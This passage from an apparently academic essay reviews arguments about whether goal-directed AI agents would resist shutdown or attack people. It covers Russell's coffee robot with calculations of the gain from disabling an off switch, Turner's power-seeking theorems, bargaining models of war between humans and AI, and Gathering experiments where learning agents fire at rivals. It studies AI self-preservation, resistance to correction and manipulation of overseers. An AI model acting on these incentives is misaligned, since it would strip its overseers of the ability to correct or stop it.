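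Omohundro allows for some exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. Another, which he credits to Carl Shulman, bears on aggression. An agent in a conflict might add to its goals a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even if doing so also harms the agent, and then show its rivals that it has done this. The threat would be credible because the agent would now want to carry it out. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that hard-to-fake rage might work as a threat in animals. Omohundro's agent reaches a similar result by planning, so vengefulness need not come from evolution.

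### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, first separates intelligence from motivation. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

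Even if final goals can vary this much, Bostrom argues that we can partly predict what an unfamiliar machine will do, because many intelligent agents are likely to pursue whatever helps with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He calls this instrumental convergence and lists five things such agents are likely to pursue: self-preservation, keeping their final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

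Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. People file tax returns because not filing would cause trouble for most of their other plans, but nobody calls that a drive.

For software, keeping the goal may matter more than keeping any particular body. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when one copy disappears, as long as another copy has the same goal. So a threatened program might copy itself rather than attack anyone. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that each copy would still usually have a reason to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

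People often gather far more than they need in order to gain status, but Bostrom thinks a machine with no social rivals could have other reasons to do so. It could turn extra matter and energy into computers, backup systems or defences, and advanced enough technology would make those resources easy to get. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to protect it. Even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had nothing better to do and checking didn't sacrifice anything that mattered to it.

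Bostrom acknowledges that those conditions are demanding. An agent without efficient technology may find that expansion takes too many resources. An agent competing with equals may find that others have already taken everything, and he admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalries change the argument. His most dramatic conclusions concern a single superintelligence without serious opponents, which would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, eliminate threats to itself. Whether ordinary agents competing for resources would attack one another depends on what they would gain and lose by fighting.

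### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's coffee robot can be modeled as a small Markov decision process in which delivering the coffee is worth 1 and nothing else has any value. If the robot walks straight to the kitchen, a human has a 1% chance of switching it off on the way. If it first presses a button that disables the human, it is certain to deliver the coffee.

Walking straight there is worth 0.99 on average. If pressing the button reduces the value by c, pressing it is worth 1 − c, which is better only when c is below 0.01. In Russell's version, pressing the button doesn't reduce the value, so the robot presses it however small the chance of shutdown.

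Zador's objection about retaliation amounts to saying that c is large. If pressing the button brings a 2% chance that people destroy the robot before it delivers, pressing is worth 0.98 and the robot should leave the human alone. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador compared the attack to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is valid but not natural. Russell replied that he had only described the best plan in the problem as he had defined it. The two claims are compatible, because whether a robot with no drives attacks may depend on how much attacking lowers its chance of delivering. Similarly, whether an animal in the Hawk-Dove game does better to fight or leave depends on the value of the resource (V) and the harm from injury (C).

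Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. This wouldn't be aggression, because it harms nobody. Russell pointed out that people still want to avoid this, since they could no longer stop the robot.

With only the single delivery to make, the robot has very little to lose from being switched off. Now suppose it earns 1 in every period while it is running, starting with the current one, and after each period there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. Later rewards count for less. A reward one period away is multiplied by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, and a reward two periods away by d². If the robot disables the switch, its total is 1 + d + d² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − d). If it leaves the switch working, it has only a 99% chance of reaching each further period, so its expected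 total is 1/(1 − 0.99d).

| Discount factor | Total with the switch disabled | Expected total with the switch working | Gain from disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90.99 | 909.01 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot should give up as much as about 50 units of reward to disable the switch, roughly 5,000 times as much as in the single-delivery case. The chance of shutdown is the same and the robot is no more attached to life, but it would lose much more future reward if it were shut down. An agent that considers only the current period gains nothing by disabling the switch, which fits Boudry's chess engine if its goal covers only the next move.

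### LeCun's replies

LeCun first replied in the Facebook thread that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee. This is true in the single-delivery problem, because the robot then has nothing left to gain. But people are most likely to need the off switch before the delivery, while the robot is doing something they dislike. The robot may also have a reason to stay on afterward, like Bostrom's paperclip checker, because it can't be certain that it succeeded. If it is 99.9% sure that the cup arrived, staying on to check and correct a failure is worth up to 0.001 of the value of a delivery. A small penalty for using electricity would outweigh that, so finite tasks do help if the robot is penalized for running.

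He also compared leaving safeguards out of the objective to building cars without brakes. A safeguard can work in this model. If the objective subtracts 1 for harming a human, the single-delivery robot will never press a button that gains it 0.01. But the robot with a discount factor of 0.99 would press it, because doing so gains the robot almost 50. The penalty therefore has to grow with the agent's potential gain, which the designers may not know.

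A penalty also applies only to the behavior it specifies. If the robot is penalized only for harming people, it could still lock the door to keep them away from the switch. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, said there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly. Russell compared the omissions to pollution, which companies cause because they leave it out when they calculate profit.

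LeCun accepted that designers would make mistakes and said they should therefore be able to update the objective. He expected this to be easier than correcting people, since engineers can change a machine's software directly. But a change of objective can look just like shutdown to an agent that cares only about its present objective. If there is a 1% chance that someone will reassign the coffee robot to watering plants before it delivers the coffee, it loses 0.01 of a coffee on average, the same as with a 1% chance of shutdown. Updating a bad objective therefore works only if the agent can't resist correction or has no reason to.

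Russell's remedy was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 10% chance of being worth −10, and a human who knows whether the plan is good will switch the robot off if it is bad. The plan is worth 9 on average if the off switch works, because the human prevents the loss, and 8 if the robot disables it. The robot should therefore give up as much as 1 in value to keep the switch. But if the human also stops one good plan in five by mistake, keeping the switch is worth only 7.2, and the robot should disable it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, likewise notes that uncertain agents prefer to defer only if their uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough.

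LeCun's other replies are about who would win a fight. He pointed out that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, and claimed that a specialised machine built to neutralise it would always win if it had similar computing resources. If he is right, attacking becomes riskier, and a capable agent will do it less often. But the agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown, and may look for a less risky way to do so.

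*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay written a month after the debate, offers a better argument for LeCun's position than the ones he used. It contrasts a cup-holding robot, whose programmers have specified every detail of its job, with a general assistant that has to work out what "fetch the coffee" means. The assistant must realise that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to prevent spills, and that downloading a picture of a cup won't do. It would be odd if an agent that understood all this also thought it was fine to kill someone on the way. Making an agent generally competent might therefore also give it some safeguards.

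This is a good reason to doubt that a capable assistant would misread a simple request so badly. But a commenter on the essay replied that such an assistant's goal is something like satisfying requests, rather than fetching coffee. It might fetch coffee perfectly and still pursue that broader goal in a harmful way, for instance by breeding creatures whose requests are easy to satisfy. An agent's understanding of what people mean protects them only if its goal is to do what they mean.

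### Boudry's conditional goals

Boudry proposes that a machine's goals should apply "only while you are running". In the Human Progress essay, he adds that any resistance to shutdown or reprogramming should reduce the machine's reward to zero. He also rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, because he thinks an AI system should be indifferent when authorised people switch it off.

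The phrase "only while you are running" can mean that the robot earns rewards only while it runs, or that shutdown counts as no loss. The first is already true of the robot in the table, which is why it gains by running longer. To make it indifferent to shutdown, designers would have to make the second true as well. For example, they could credit the robot, at the moment someone switches it off, with everything it would otherwise have expected to earn. Its total would then be 100 whether or not the switch worked, so it wouldn't give up any reward to disable the switch or to repair a broken one.

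The zero-reward clause works in the coffee example, because pressing the button would then earn 0 and leaving it alone would earn 0.99. But it works only if resistance is recognised as such. A robot that persuades its supervisor to go home early, for example, has reduced the chance of shutdown without disobeying anyone. Clark argues that even a system that truly values human welfare could have reason to influence the few people able to overrule it, since this need not hurt them.

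A time limit reduces the incentive to disable the switch but doesn't remove it. If the robot earns 1 per period for 10 periods, with no discounting and the same 1% risk after each one, disabling the switch gains it 0.44. Over 100 periods it gains 36.6. So Boudry is right that short tasks are safer, but giving an agent a project lasting several months removes much of that protection.

Boudry thinks that people expect machines to have persistent goals because, until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew had evolved. This may explain why people so easily fear such machines. But the argument from instrumental convergence requires only a goal that extends past the moment when somebody might intervene, not one that lasts forever or holds in every situation. A long assignment can produce such a goal, as can natural selection.

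### Turner's theorem

Zador guessed in the thread that killing all humans is the best strategy in a vanishingly small share of scenarios, close to "a set of measure 0". Russell's single example can't show how common such scenarios are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took up the related question of which actions are best for most of the reward functions (assignments of value to each state) that an agent might have in a given environment.

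Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one room, and the right path leads to a hall with doors to three rooms. None of the four rooms has an exit, so a patient agent cares only about the reward in the room where it ends up. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to have the highest one, so going right is best three quarters of the time. If the room on the left stands for shutdown, the agent does better by staying in operation under three quarters of these reward functions, even though none of them includes a separate reward for survival.

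Turner and colleagues compare reward functions in pairs, without assuming that rewards are random draws. They take any reward function that makes left best and swap the reward in the left room with the reward in one of the right rooms, which makes right best. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so those favouring left can't be the majority. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended this argument to count several partners for each reward function. For example, four different rewards can be arranged in the rooms in 24 ways, of which 6 favour left and 18 favour right.

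Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a single reward averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4, so a hall that leads to three outcomes gives more power than a room that leads to one. They apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost can reach only one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost.

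The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows the best possible policy for its reward function.
- In the results about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run. One that cared only about the next step would compare the left room with the hall itself, and would be equally likely to prefer either.
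- The larger set of outcomes must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping rewards makes sense.
- Each way of rearranging the rewards counts equally, although designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them.

Turner and colleagues discuss the last of these themselves. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, so the tendency isn't universal.

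The fork example also has only one agent. The theorem shows that most agents have a reason to avoid the dead end, but not that they would have to hurt anyone to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering other agents. So nobody has shown that most goals favour aggression, and Zador's guess about killing all humans may still be right.

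Turner and Tadepalli also showed that the agent doesn't need to be perfect. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An agent that always goes left, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable. If every setting that leads left has three distinct variants that lead right, at least three times as many settings lead right as left. This argument applies to many imperfect agents, including some that learn by trial and error.

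The tendency to survive comes from choosing actions for their consequences, so it matters whether the settings redirect the agent's immediate actions or their eventual results. Turner and Tadepalli imagine the start of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where four of the five possible moves lead to death. An agent that scores the moves themselves will therefore die under most settings. An agent that scores where it ends up will survive under most settings, because a living player can reach far more endings.

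### How strong the tendency is

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts part of this argument but thinks its defenders exaggerate it. According to Clark, Gallow analyses agents with randomly selected desires and finds only biases towards certain choices, including keeping their desires and making "choices which afford more choices later on". Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation and concludes that the odds of such an agent choosing to promote its own survival are no better than even.

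A small bias is easy to overcome. In the fork example, suppose that rewards are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and that agents incur a penalty for going right. With no penalty, 75% of agents go right. A penalty of 0.1 reduces this to 65%, and a penalty of 0.25 leaves the agents about evenly split. If disabling a switch or fighting a human carries a large penalty, we can't predict much about what an agent will do from knowing that most goals favour survival when there is no penalty.

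Clark replies that a goal such as fetching coffee gives an agent a reason to keep running, regardless of what other goals were possible. If the agent must operate until noon to succeed, shutdown at ten reduces its chance of success, and this doesn't depend on its desires being selected at random. Clark is right, which is why Russell's example withstands Gallow's criticism. But Clark concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The incentive could also lead an agent to make itself indispensable, or to influence its overseers, if that is easier than attacking them.

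In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to say more exactly when power is useful to agents with unknown goals. On the simplest of his definitions, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every outcome the other offers and at least one more. Suppose an agent can enter a situation that offers only outcome A or one that lets it choose A or B. If it prefers B, it enters the second situation. If it prefers A, it can get A either way and may as well toss a coin. An agent equally likely to prefer either outcome therefore enters the second situation three quarters of the time, but it would give something up to do so only if it preferred B.

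Tarsney also defines a stronger kind of power. One situation gives an agent more of this power than another if, whatever the agent wants, it can improve on everything the other situation offers. Money or energy might come close to providing this. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the more powerful situation, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. Tarsney answers that even simple results can be informative, because they show that agents may make sacrifices for power, not just accept it when it requires none.

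Survival fits Tarsney's definitions if an agent that stays alive could always bring about whatever would have happened after its destruction by doing nothing. Staying alive then adds options without taking any away. He calls this an idealisation, and thinks most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

In those cases, which option gives more power can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking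 of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

This problem matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive, unless they already expected to do very well without it or getting it had very serious drawbacks. In a world where many powerful agents keep one another in check, pursuing power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how AI systems would behave in such a world.

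Like Turner and colleagues, he leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. For example, when friends order pizza and all will accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't defer.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

The coffee calculation and the theorem by Turner and colleagues concern agents that choose the best action for a stated reward. A trained system may not choose the best action, and it may not pursue that reward. Turner warned that reward doesn't automatically become an agent's goal, so the share of reward functions that favour survival may differ from the share of trained agents whose goals favour it. For example, three quarters of possible rewards could favour survival even if a particular training method nearly always produced agents that ignored it.

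LeCun also said in the 2019 debate that AI systems of the time optimised an objective during training but then carried out the task without regard to that objective, so they couldn't invent new strategies for achieving it. A robot that has only learned a habit of walking to the kitchen won't work out that it should disable a switch. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that compares plans while operating, as a general assistant must when given an unfamiliar task.

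Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, an early method of deep reinforcement learning, couldn't learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward could make its agents look for treasure elsewhere. Later methods explore the game much better, so changing the reward can send their agents to distant rooms. The same ability that makes an agent useful for many tasks could let it discover that staying in operation helps with them. They call this speculation, and it depends on different rewards producing different goals inside the trained agent.

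Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close part of the gap in 2023. By Clark's account, they assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with its behaviour in training, and argued that it would then be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical, not experimental. Training that penalises resistance can rule out some goals, but several others may fit the same training record and differ only in situations that never came up. For instance, an agent that accepted shutdown a thousand times because resisting never worked has the same record as one that doesn't mind being switched off. To tell them apart, researchers have to give a trained system a real opportunity to resist.

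## When the pursuit of resources leads to attacks on rivals

An agent can pursue resources without attacking anyone. A company that needs electricity buys it, and a bird that finds a berry bush occupied usually flies to another. So even if most goals give an agent reason to gather resources, it has reason to attack only if three further conditions hold. Another agent must hold or want the same thing, with no equally good substitute nearby. The attacker must gain more from the attack than it loses through injury, retaliation and lost trade. And no available deal can leave the attacker better off than fighting would.

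Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a toy universe of regions filled with 0s and 1s, where nobody resists the agent. The agent can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, then use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. If the other regions contain enough 0s, its best plan is to burn every digit in the neglected region, or all but one. It would do this even if people lived there and it had no hostility toward them.

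An agent that always has a use for more resources, unlike an ape that can eat only so many figs, has reason to take Earth's resources even if there are plenty elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested instead that this abundance would lead powerful machines to leave humanity alone. If a population can resist or trade, however, the agent may gain more by cooperating. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to cooperate for as long as cooperation gains them more than force would.

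### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes began with two people who want the same thing and can't both have it. Neither is strong enough to be safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others. Hobbes argued that where no government restrains people, they quarrel for three main reasons. Competition leads them to attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation.

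Attacking for gain requires only a goal and a rival who stands in the way. Hobbes describes attacking for safety as a result of reasoning. If others may attack later, he argues, the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means overpowering them first. An agent that feels no fear can reason the same way if it thinks an attack is likely enough and would lose something if attacked.

Hobbes wrote that people fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" because they want others to value them as highly as they value themselves. This concern for reputation looks like an evolved drive, but a reputation can also be useful. Suppose an agent could lose 10 units in a fight over a prize worth 1. If giving way would encourage ten later rivals to take 5 units each, fighting would save 50. An agent with no pride could therefore fight over a trifle if somebody is watching and more disputes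 are likely.

Hobbes also saw that one person's drive can change what is sensible for everyone else. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Neighbours who would have been content with modest holdings then have to expand too or be overrun. A machine with no wish to dominate could be in the same position if it had to deal with people who did want to dominate.

### Why a bargain usually beats a fight

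Fighting destroys things, so two rivals should be able to do better by dividing the prize without a fight. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that many standard explanations of war show why a country might expect to gain from attacking, but not why it couldn't gain more from an agreement.

Suppose two sides dispute 100 units of a resource. The stronger side would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10 units. On average, a fight is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the stronger side and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the weaker. The two values add up to only 80, so any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 is better for both. If it gets 60, for example, each side has 10 more than it would expect from fighting.

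More generally, let p be one side's chance of winning, and let a and b be the losses that side and its opponent would suffer from the fighting itself, as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to a fight if the deal gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b. This range has width a + b, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for agreement. The animals in the Hawk-Dove game can't make such offers, which is why some of their fights happen.

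Fearon assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to receiving its average value for certain. Some goals violate this assumption. An agent that needs at least 80 units to finish a project, and has no use for fewer, would rather take a 60% chance of winning all 100 units than a guaranteed 60.

The argument also fails if the two sides enjoy fighting. If each got as much satisfaction from the fight as from 12 extra units, fighting would be worth 62 to the stronger side and 42 to the weaker, and no division of 100 could give both sides that much. Evolved drives could matter a great deal here, because two agents that enjoy fighting would fight in the same position where two that want only the units would settle.

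### Hidden strength

Rivals without such drives may still fail to settle because they disagree about who would win. Suppose they are competing for a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the stronger side puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and the weaker side puts its own at 0.5, they will demand at least 70 and 40, which adds up to more than the resource is worth. They could share what they know, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Revealing a battle plan might prove a side's strength, but it would also help the enemy prepare.

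A side may also hide how much a fight would hurt it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a fight would do damage worth 30 to the weaker side and a 40% chance that it would do damage worth 10, and only the weaker side knows which. The stronger side can demand 70, which the weaker side will accept in either case (assuming it accepts any deal no worse than fighting), or 90, which the weaker side will accept only if the damage would be 30. Demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average. The stronger side therefore does better by demanding 90, even though this creates a 40% risk of a fight that leaves both sides worse off than if it had demanded slightly less than 70.

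The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), expects hidden strength to be an unusually serious problem between people and AI systems of roughly equal power. Multiple-choice test scores can't be converted into odds of winning a conflict, and there is no earlier war to learn from. Many people might also see no need to bargain with AI systems because they assume such systems could never be more than tools. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that machines, unlike people, may be able to address the problem by copying themselves and letting their rivals inspect the copies. This would help only if the rivals could understand what they were inspecting.

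Hidden strength explains long wars poorly, though, because fighting reveals each side's strength. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites Fearon's finding that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually have an accurate idea of what the other can do.

### Promises that nobody can trust

Some prizes are hard to divide. Fearon gives the example of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain. The two sides could draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. With the numbers above, a draw that gives the stronger side a 60% chance of winning is worth 60 to it and 40 to its rival, so both should prefer it to fighting. But whoever loses the draw gets nothing, and could still expect 50 from a fight if it is the stronger side or 30 if it is the weaker. Powell concludes that the underlying problem with an indivisible prize is getting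 the loser to keep its promise to accept the result.

A fast shift in power makes promises especially hard to trust. Suppose two sides have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes all 200. The side that is stronger now would win a war this year with probability 0.6, but its rival is growing so quickly that by next year its chance of winning will have fallen to 0.1.

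Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to the declining side. If it waits, a fight next year will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so its rival will have no reason to give it anything then. Even if the rival hands over all 100 units this year, waiting is worth only 100, so the declining side does better to attack.

Yet both would prefer a deal in which the declining side got all 100 this year and 15 next year. It would have 115 instead of 110, and its rival would have 85 instead of the 70 it could expect from a war. But next year the rival could keep the 15 without risking anything. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, it could still threaten a fight worth 30 to it next year, so anything over 80 this year would make waiting worthwhile. A gradual decline, unlike a sudden one, leaves time to compensate the declining side while it can still defend its share.

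Neither side in this example hates the other or misjudges its strength. In Fearon's account, the declining side wants to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once it was weak, and it may not even expect its rival to attack later.

An advantage to striking first can have a similar effect. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The threat of later punishment often keeps people honest, but it doesn't work here because the victim would be dead. In the example with 100 units, suppose that attacking first adds 0.15 to either side's chance of winning. The stronger side then needs at least 65 units to hold back and the weaker side at least 45, which add up to more than 100. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often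 so large, since European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons for some time before July 1914. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of deals that both sides would accept.

Goldstein thinks power could shift very quickly between people and AI systems, because the systems sometimes improve in sudden jumps and may help to improve themselves. The most obvious agreements between them would also shift power, since an AI system would be weaker in every later dispute if it accepted a working off switch and stronger if people allowed it to improve itself. He therefore suggests capping increases in AI capabilities.

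Clifton notes that advanced systems might solve the problem of trust by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. But they may be able to start a war well before they can do that. Firm commitments can also backfire. If two agents each bind themselves to accept no less than 60 of the 100 units before learning what the other has done, they will fight even though both would have preferred an even split.

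These models apply mainly to sides of comparable strength. Goldstein says that they don't apply to people who step on anthills. When the sides are very unequal, the formula still gives a range of deals that both prefer to fighting, but the weaker side can lose nearly everything without a fight. If the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning and each side would lose half a unit by fighting, whoever won, those deals leave the weaker side with between 0.5 and 1.5 units out of 100.

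### Zador's objection and Russell's reply

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador warned that people would retaliate and suggested that they might also build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. He thought people overrate killing as a solution because they so often resort to it themselves, although it is not especially common in nature or effective in the long run.

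Fearon's argument supports Zador beyond what Zador claimed. Retaliation makes a fight more damaging for the attacker, which both discourages attack and leaves more room for a deal. But it deters an attacker only if somebody can still strike back and knows whom to strike, so a first strike that disables the other side avoids it, as does an attack that nobody can trace. Zador was also arguing against a plan to kill all humans, while the coffee robot only has to disable one person for a few minutes. Retaliation for that may be smaller or come too late to stop the delivery.

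The protector robots might also be dangerous. Bengio understood Russell to worry that they would be armed and could themselves have badly chosen objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

Russell's reply that the force field would leave people unable to stop the robot also matters for aggression, because the force field would strengthen the robot in any later dispute. People who see the robot building one can expect their own position to weaken, so they have a reason to act at once, while the switch still works. A robot that expects this has a reason to disable them first. If it would probably lose that fight, it does better to leave the switch alone, so Zador is right that the outcome depends on how people can respond.

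Powell describes another way a peaceful arrangement can break down. Guarding against an attack year after year may use more resources than fighting a single war that removes the threat. A robot that had to defend its switch indefinitely could likewise conclude that attacking the people who wanted to use the switch would take fewer resources.

### What goals leave unexplained

A goal can therefore be enough to produce a planned attack for gain, a pre-emptive attack, or retaliation meant to deter others. All three are proactive in the sense that the attacker expects to be better off. Revenge can also be proactive in this sense, even when carrying it out is a loss, if the agent committed to it beforehand to make its threats believable, as in the case Omohundro credits to Shulman.

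People seem to base retaliation partly on such calculations. In *Honor in the Wild* (2023), Windzio and Baier analysed survey data from more than 25,000 adolescents, aged about 15, in more than 1,300 school classes. They measured how strongly each pupil endorsed answering an attack with violence. Pupils who endorsed it more were more violent, but the link was weaker in classes where the attitude was common, as expected if pupils consider the risk that a victim will hit back. Two other results fit this explanation less well. Windzio and Baier had expected more violence in classes where pupils differed widely in this attitude, because bullies could pick out easy targets, but the data didn't support this. They also calculated that deterrence would have to be unrealistically strong to bring violence in the most retaliatory classes down to the average. The survey can't show whether the remaining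 violence comes from anger or misread threats.

Rage is harder to explain by goals alone, because an enraged animal may keep attacking when it would do better to leave. It is also harder to explain revenge that nobody will hear about, against someone the avenger never threatened beforehand and will never meet again, or fighting over a rank that brings no food, mates, safety or influence. An agent that calculated correctly and cared only about delivering coffee would avoid all of these, because they take time and risk damage without helping the delivery.

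An agent meant to deliver coffee might not avoid fights with rivals if it also had another final goal. Clifton discusses spite, which is wanting another agent to do badly, and unforgivingness, which is preferring to punish a rival indefinitely over accepting a settlement one dislikes. A spiteful agent counts its rival's injuries as a gain that partly offsets its own, so it will accept fewer deals. Reasoning about how to deliver coffee doesn't produce spite, except perhaps as a deliberate threat. Evolution can produce it, and Clifton thinks some kinds of AI training could too.

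## Fighting and rank in learning agents with no ancestors

If aggression required an evolutionary history, an agent without one would never develop it. Researchers can test this with reinforcement learning by putting neural networks together in a simple world and rewarding each one only for collecting something. The networks start with random weights, the numbers that determine how they respond to what they observe. They have no ancestors and have not been trained on human text, and attacking brings them no direct reward. If they learn to attack anyway, the explanation has to lie in the world, the reward and the learning process.

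### Gathering

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind tested learning agents in a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a small grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and another grows in the same place after a fixed delay. The agents can also fire a beam ahead of them, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses reward from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

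Each agent was a separate deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. The share of actions an agent took at random fell from 100% at the start of training to 10% by the end, so agents tried the beam without instruction. Otherwise, an agent took the action with the highest estimate. It corrected its estimates as rewards came in. Training lasted 40 million steps.

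Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. The differences appeared early in training, and later changes in an agent's rate of fire were almost always increases.

A made-up example shows why both settings matter. Suppose apples grow at a rate of 0.2 per step, and an agent can eat at most one every two steps. Two agents sharing the apples get 0.1 each per step, and one agent alone gets 0.2. An agent that spends five steps attacking its rival eats nothing during that time, so it misses 0.5 apples. If the attack removes the rival for 25 steps, the attacker gains 2.5 apples, but if it removes the rival for only five steps, the attacker just breaks even. If one apple grew every step, each agent could eat as fast as possible with or without a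 rival, so the attacker would miss 2.5 apples and gain nothing.

The trained agents behaved much like this. When apples grew back fast enough, even the agents that gave the most weight to later rewards did not learn to attack. Where apples were scarcer, these patient agents fired more than impatient ones, probably because an attacker gains only from the apples it collects afterwards. Likewise, the more the coffee robot valued later rewards, the more reason it had to disable its off switch.

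Agents with larger networks also fired more in Gathering, but they cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two agents chase a prey, and both can earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. The Wolfpack result counts against the idea that greater intelligence makes agents aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks were better at learning the harder skill in each game, which was hitting a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating a hunt in Wolfpack. This explanation fits Zador and LeCun's view that intelligence does not itself create a wish to dominate. However, the firing in Gathering suggests that agents without such a wish can still be a cause for concern.

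Leibo and colleagues then matched agents trained where apples were plentiful against agents trained where they were scarce. When individual and shared interests conflicted, the payoffs usually formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent earned more by attacking whatever its rival did, although both would have earned more if neither attacked. Two attackers took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an attacker had none. The payoffs therefore rewarded attacking for both gain and safety, two of Hobbes's causes of quarrel, even though the agents couldn't reason about either.

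Gathering is not a direct test of Russell's robot, because a deep Q-network does not compare plans. It has learned that firing tends to bring reward when the screen looks a certain way. The attacks are proactive in that they gain apples, but a cue triggers them, much as the sight of a rival triggers a stag's attack. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only habitual behaviour. Such a habit might well persist for a while if apples suddenly became plentiful, just as an evolved drive can outlast the conditions that favoured it.

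*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports similar behaviour in a gathering game with a much larger population. The agents learned to rush for the food first, but when two came close, they tried to kill each other. The paper is a software demonstration and gives no figures for how often this happened.

### The commons

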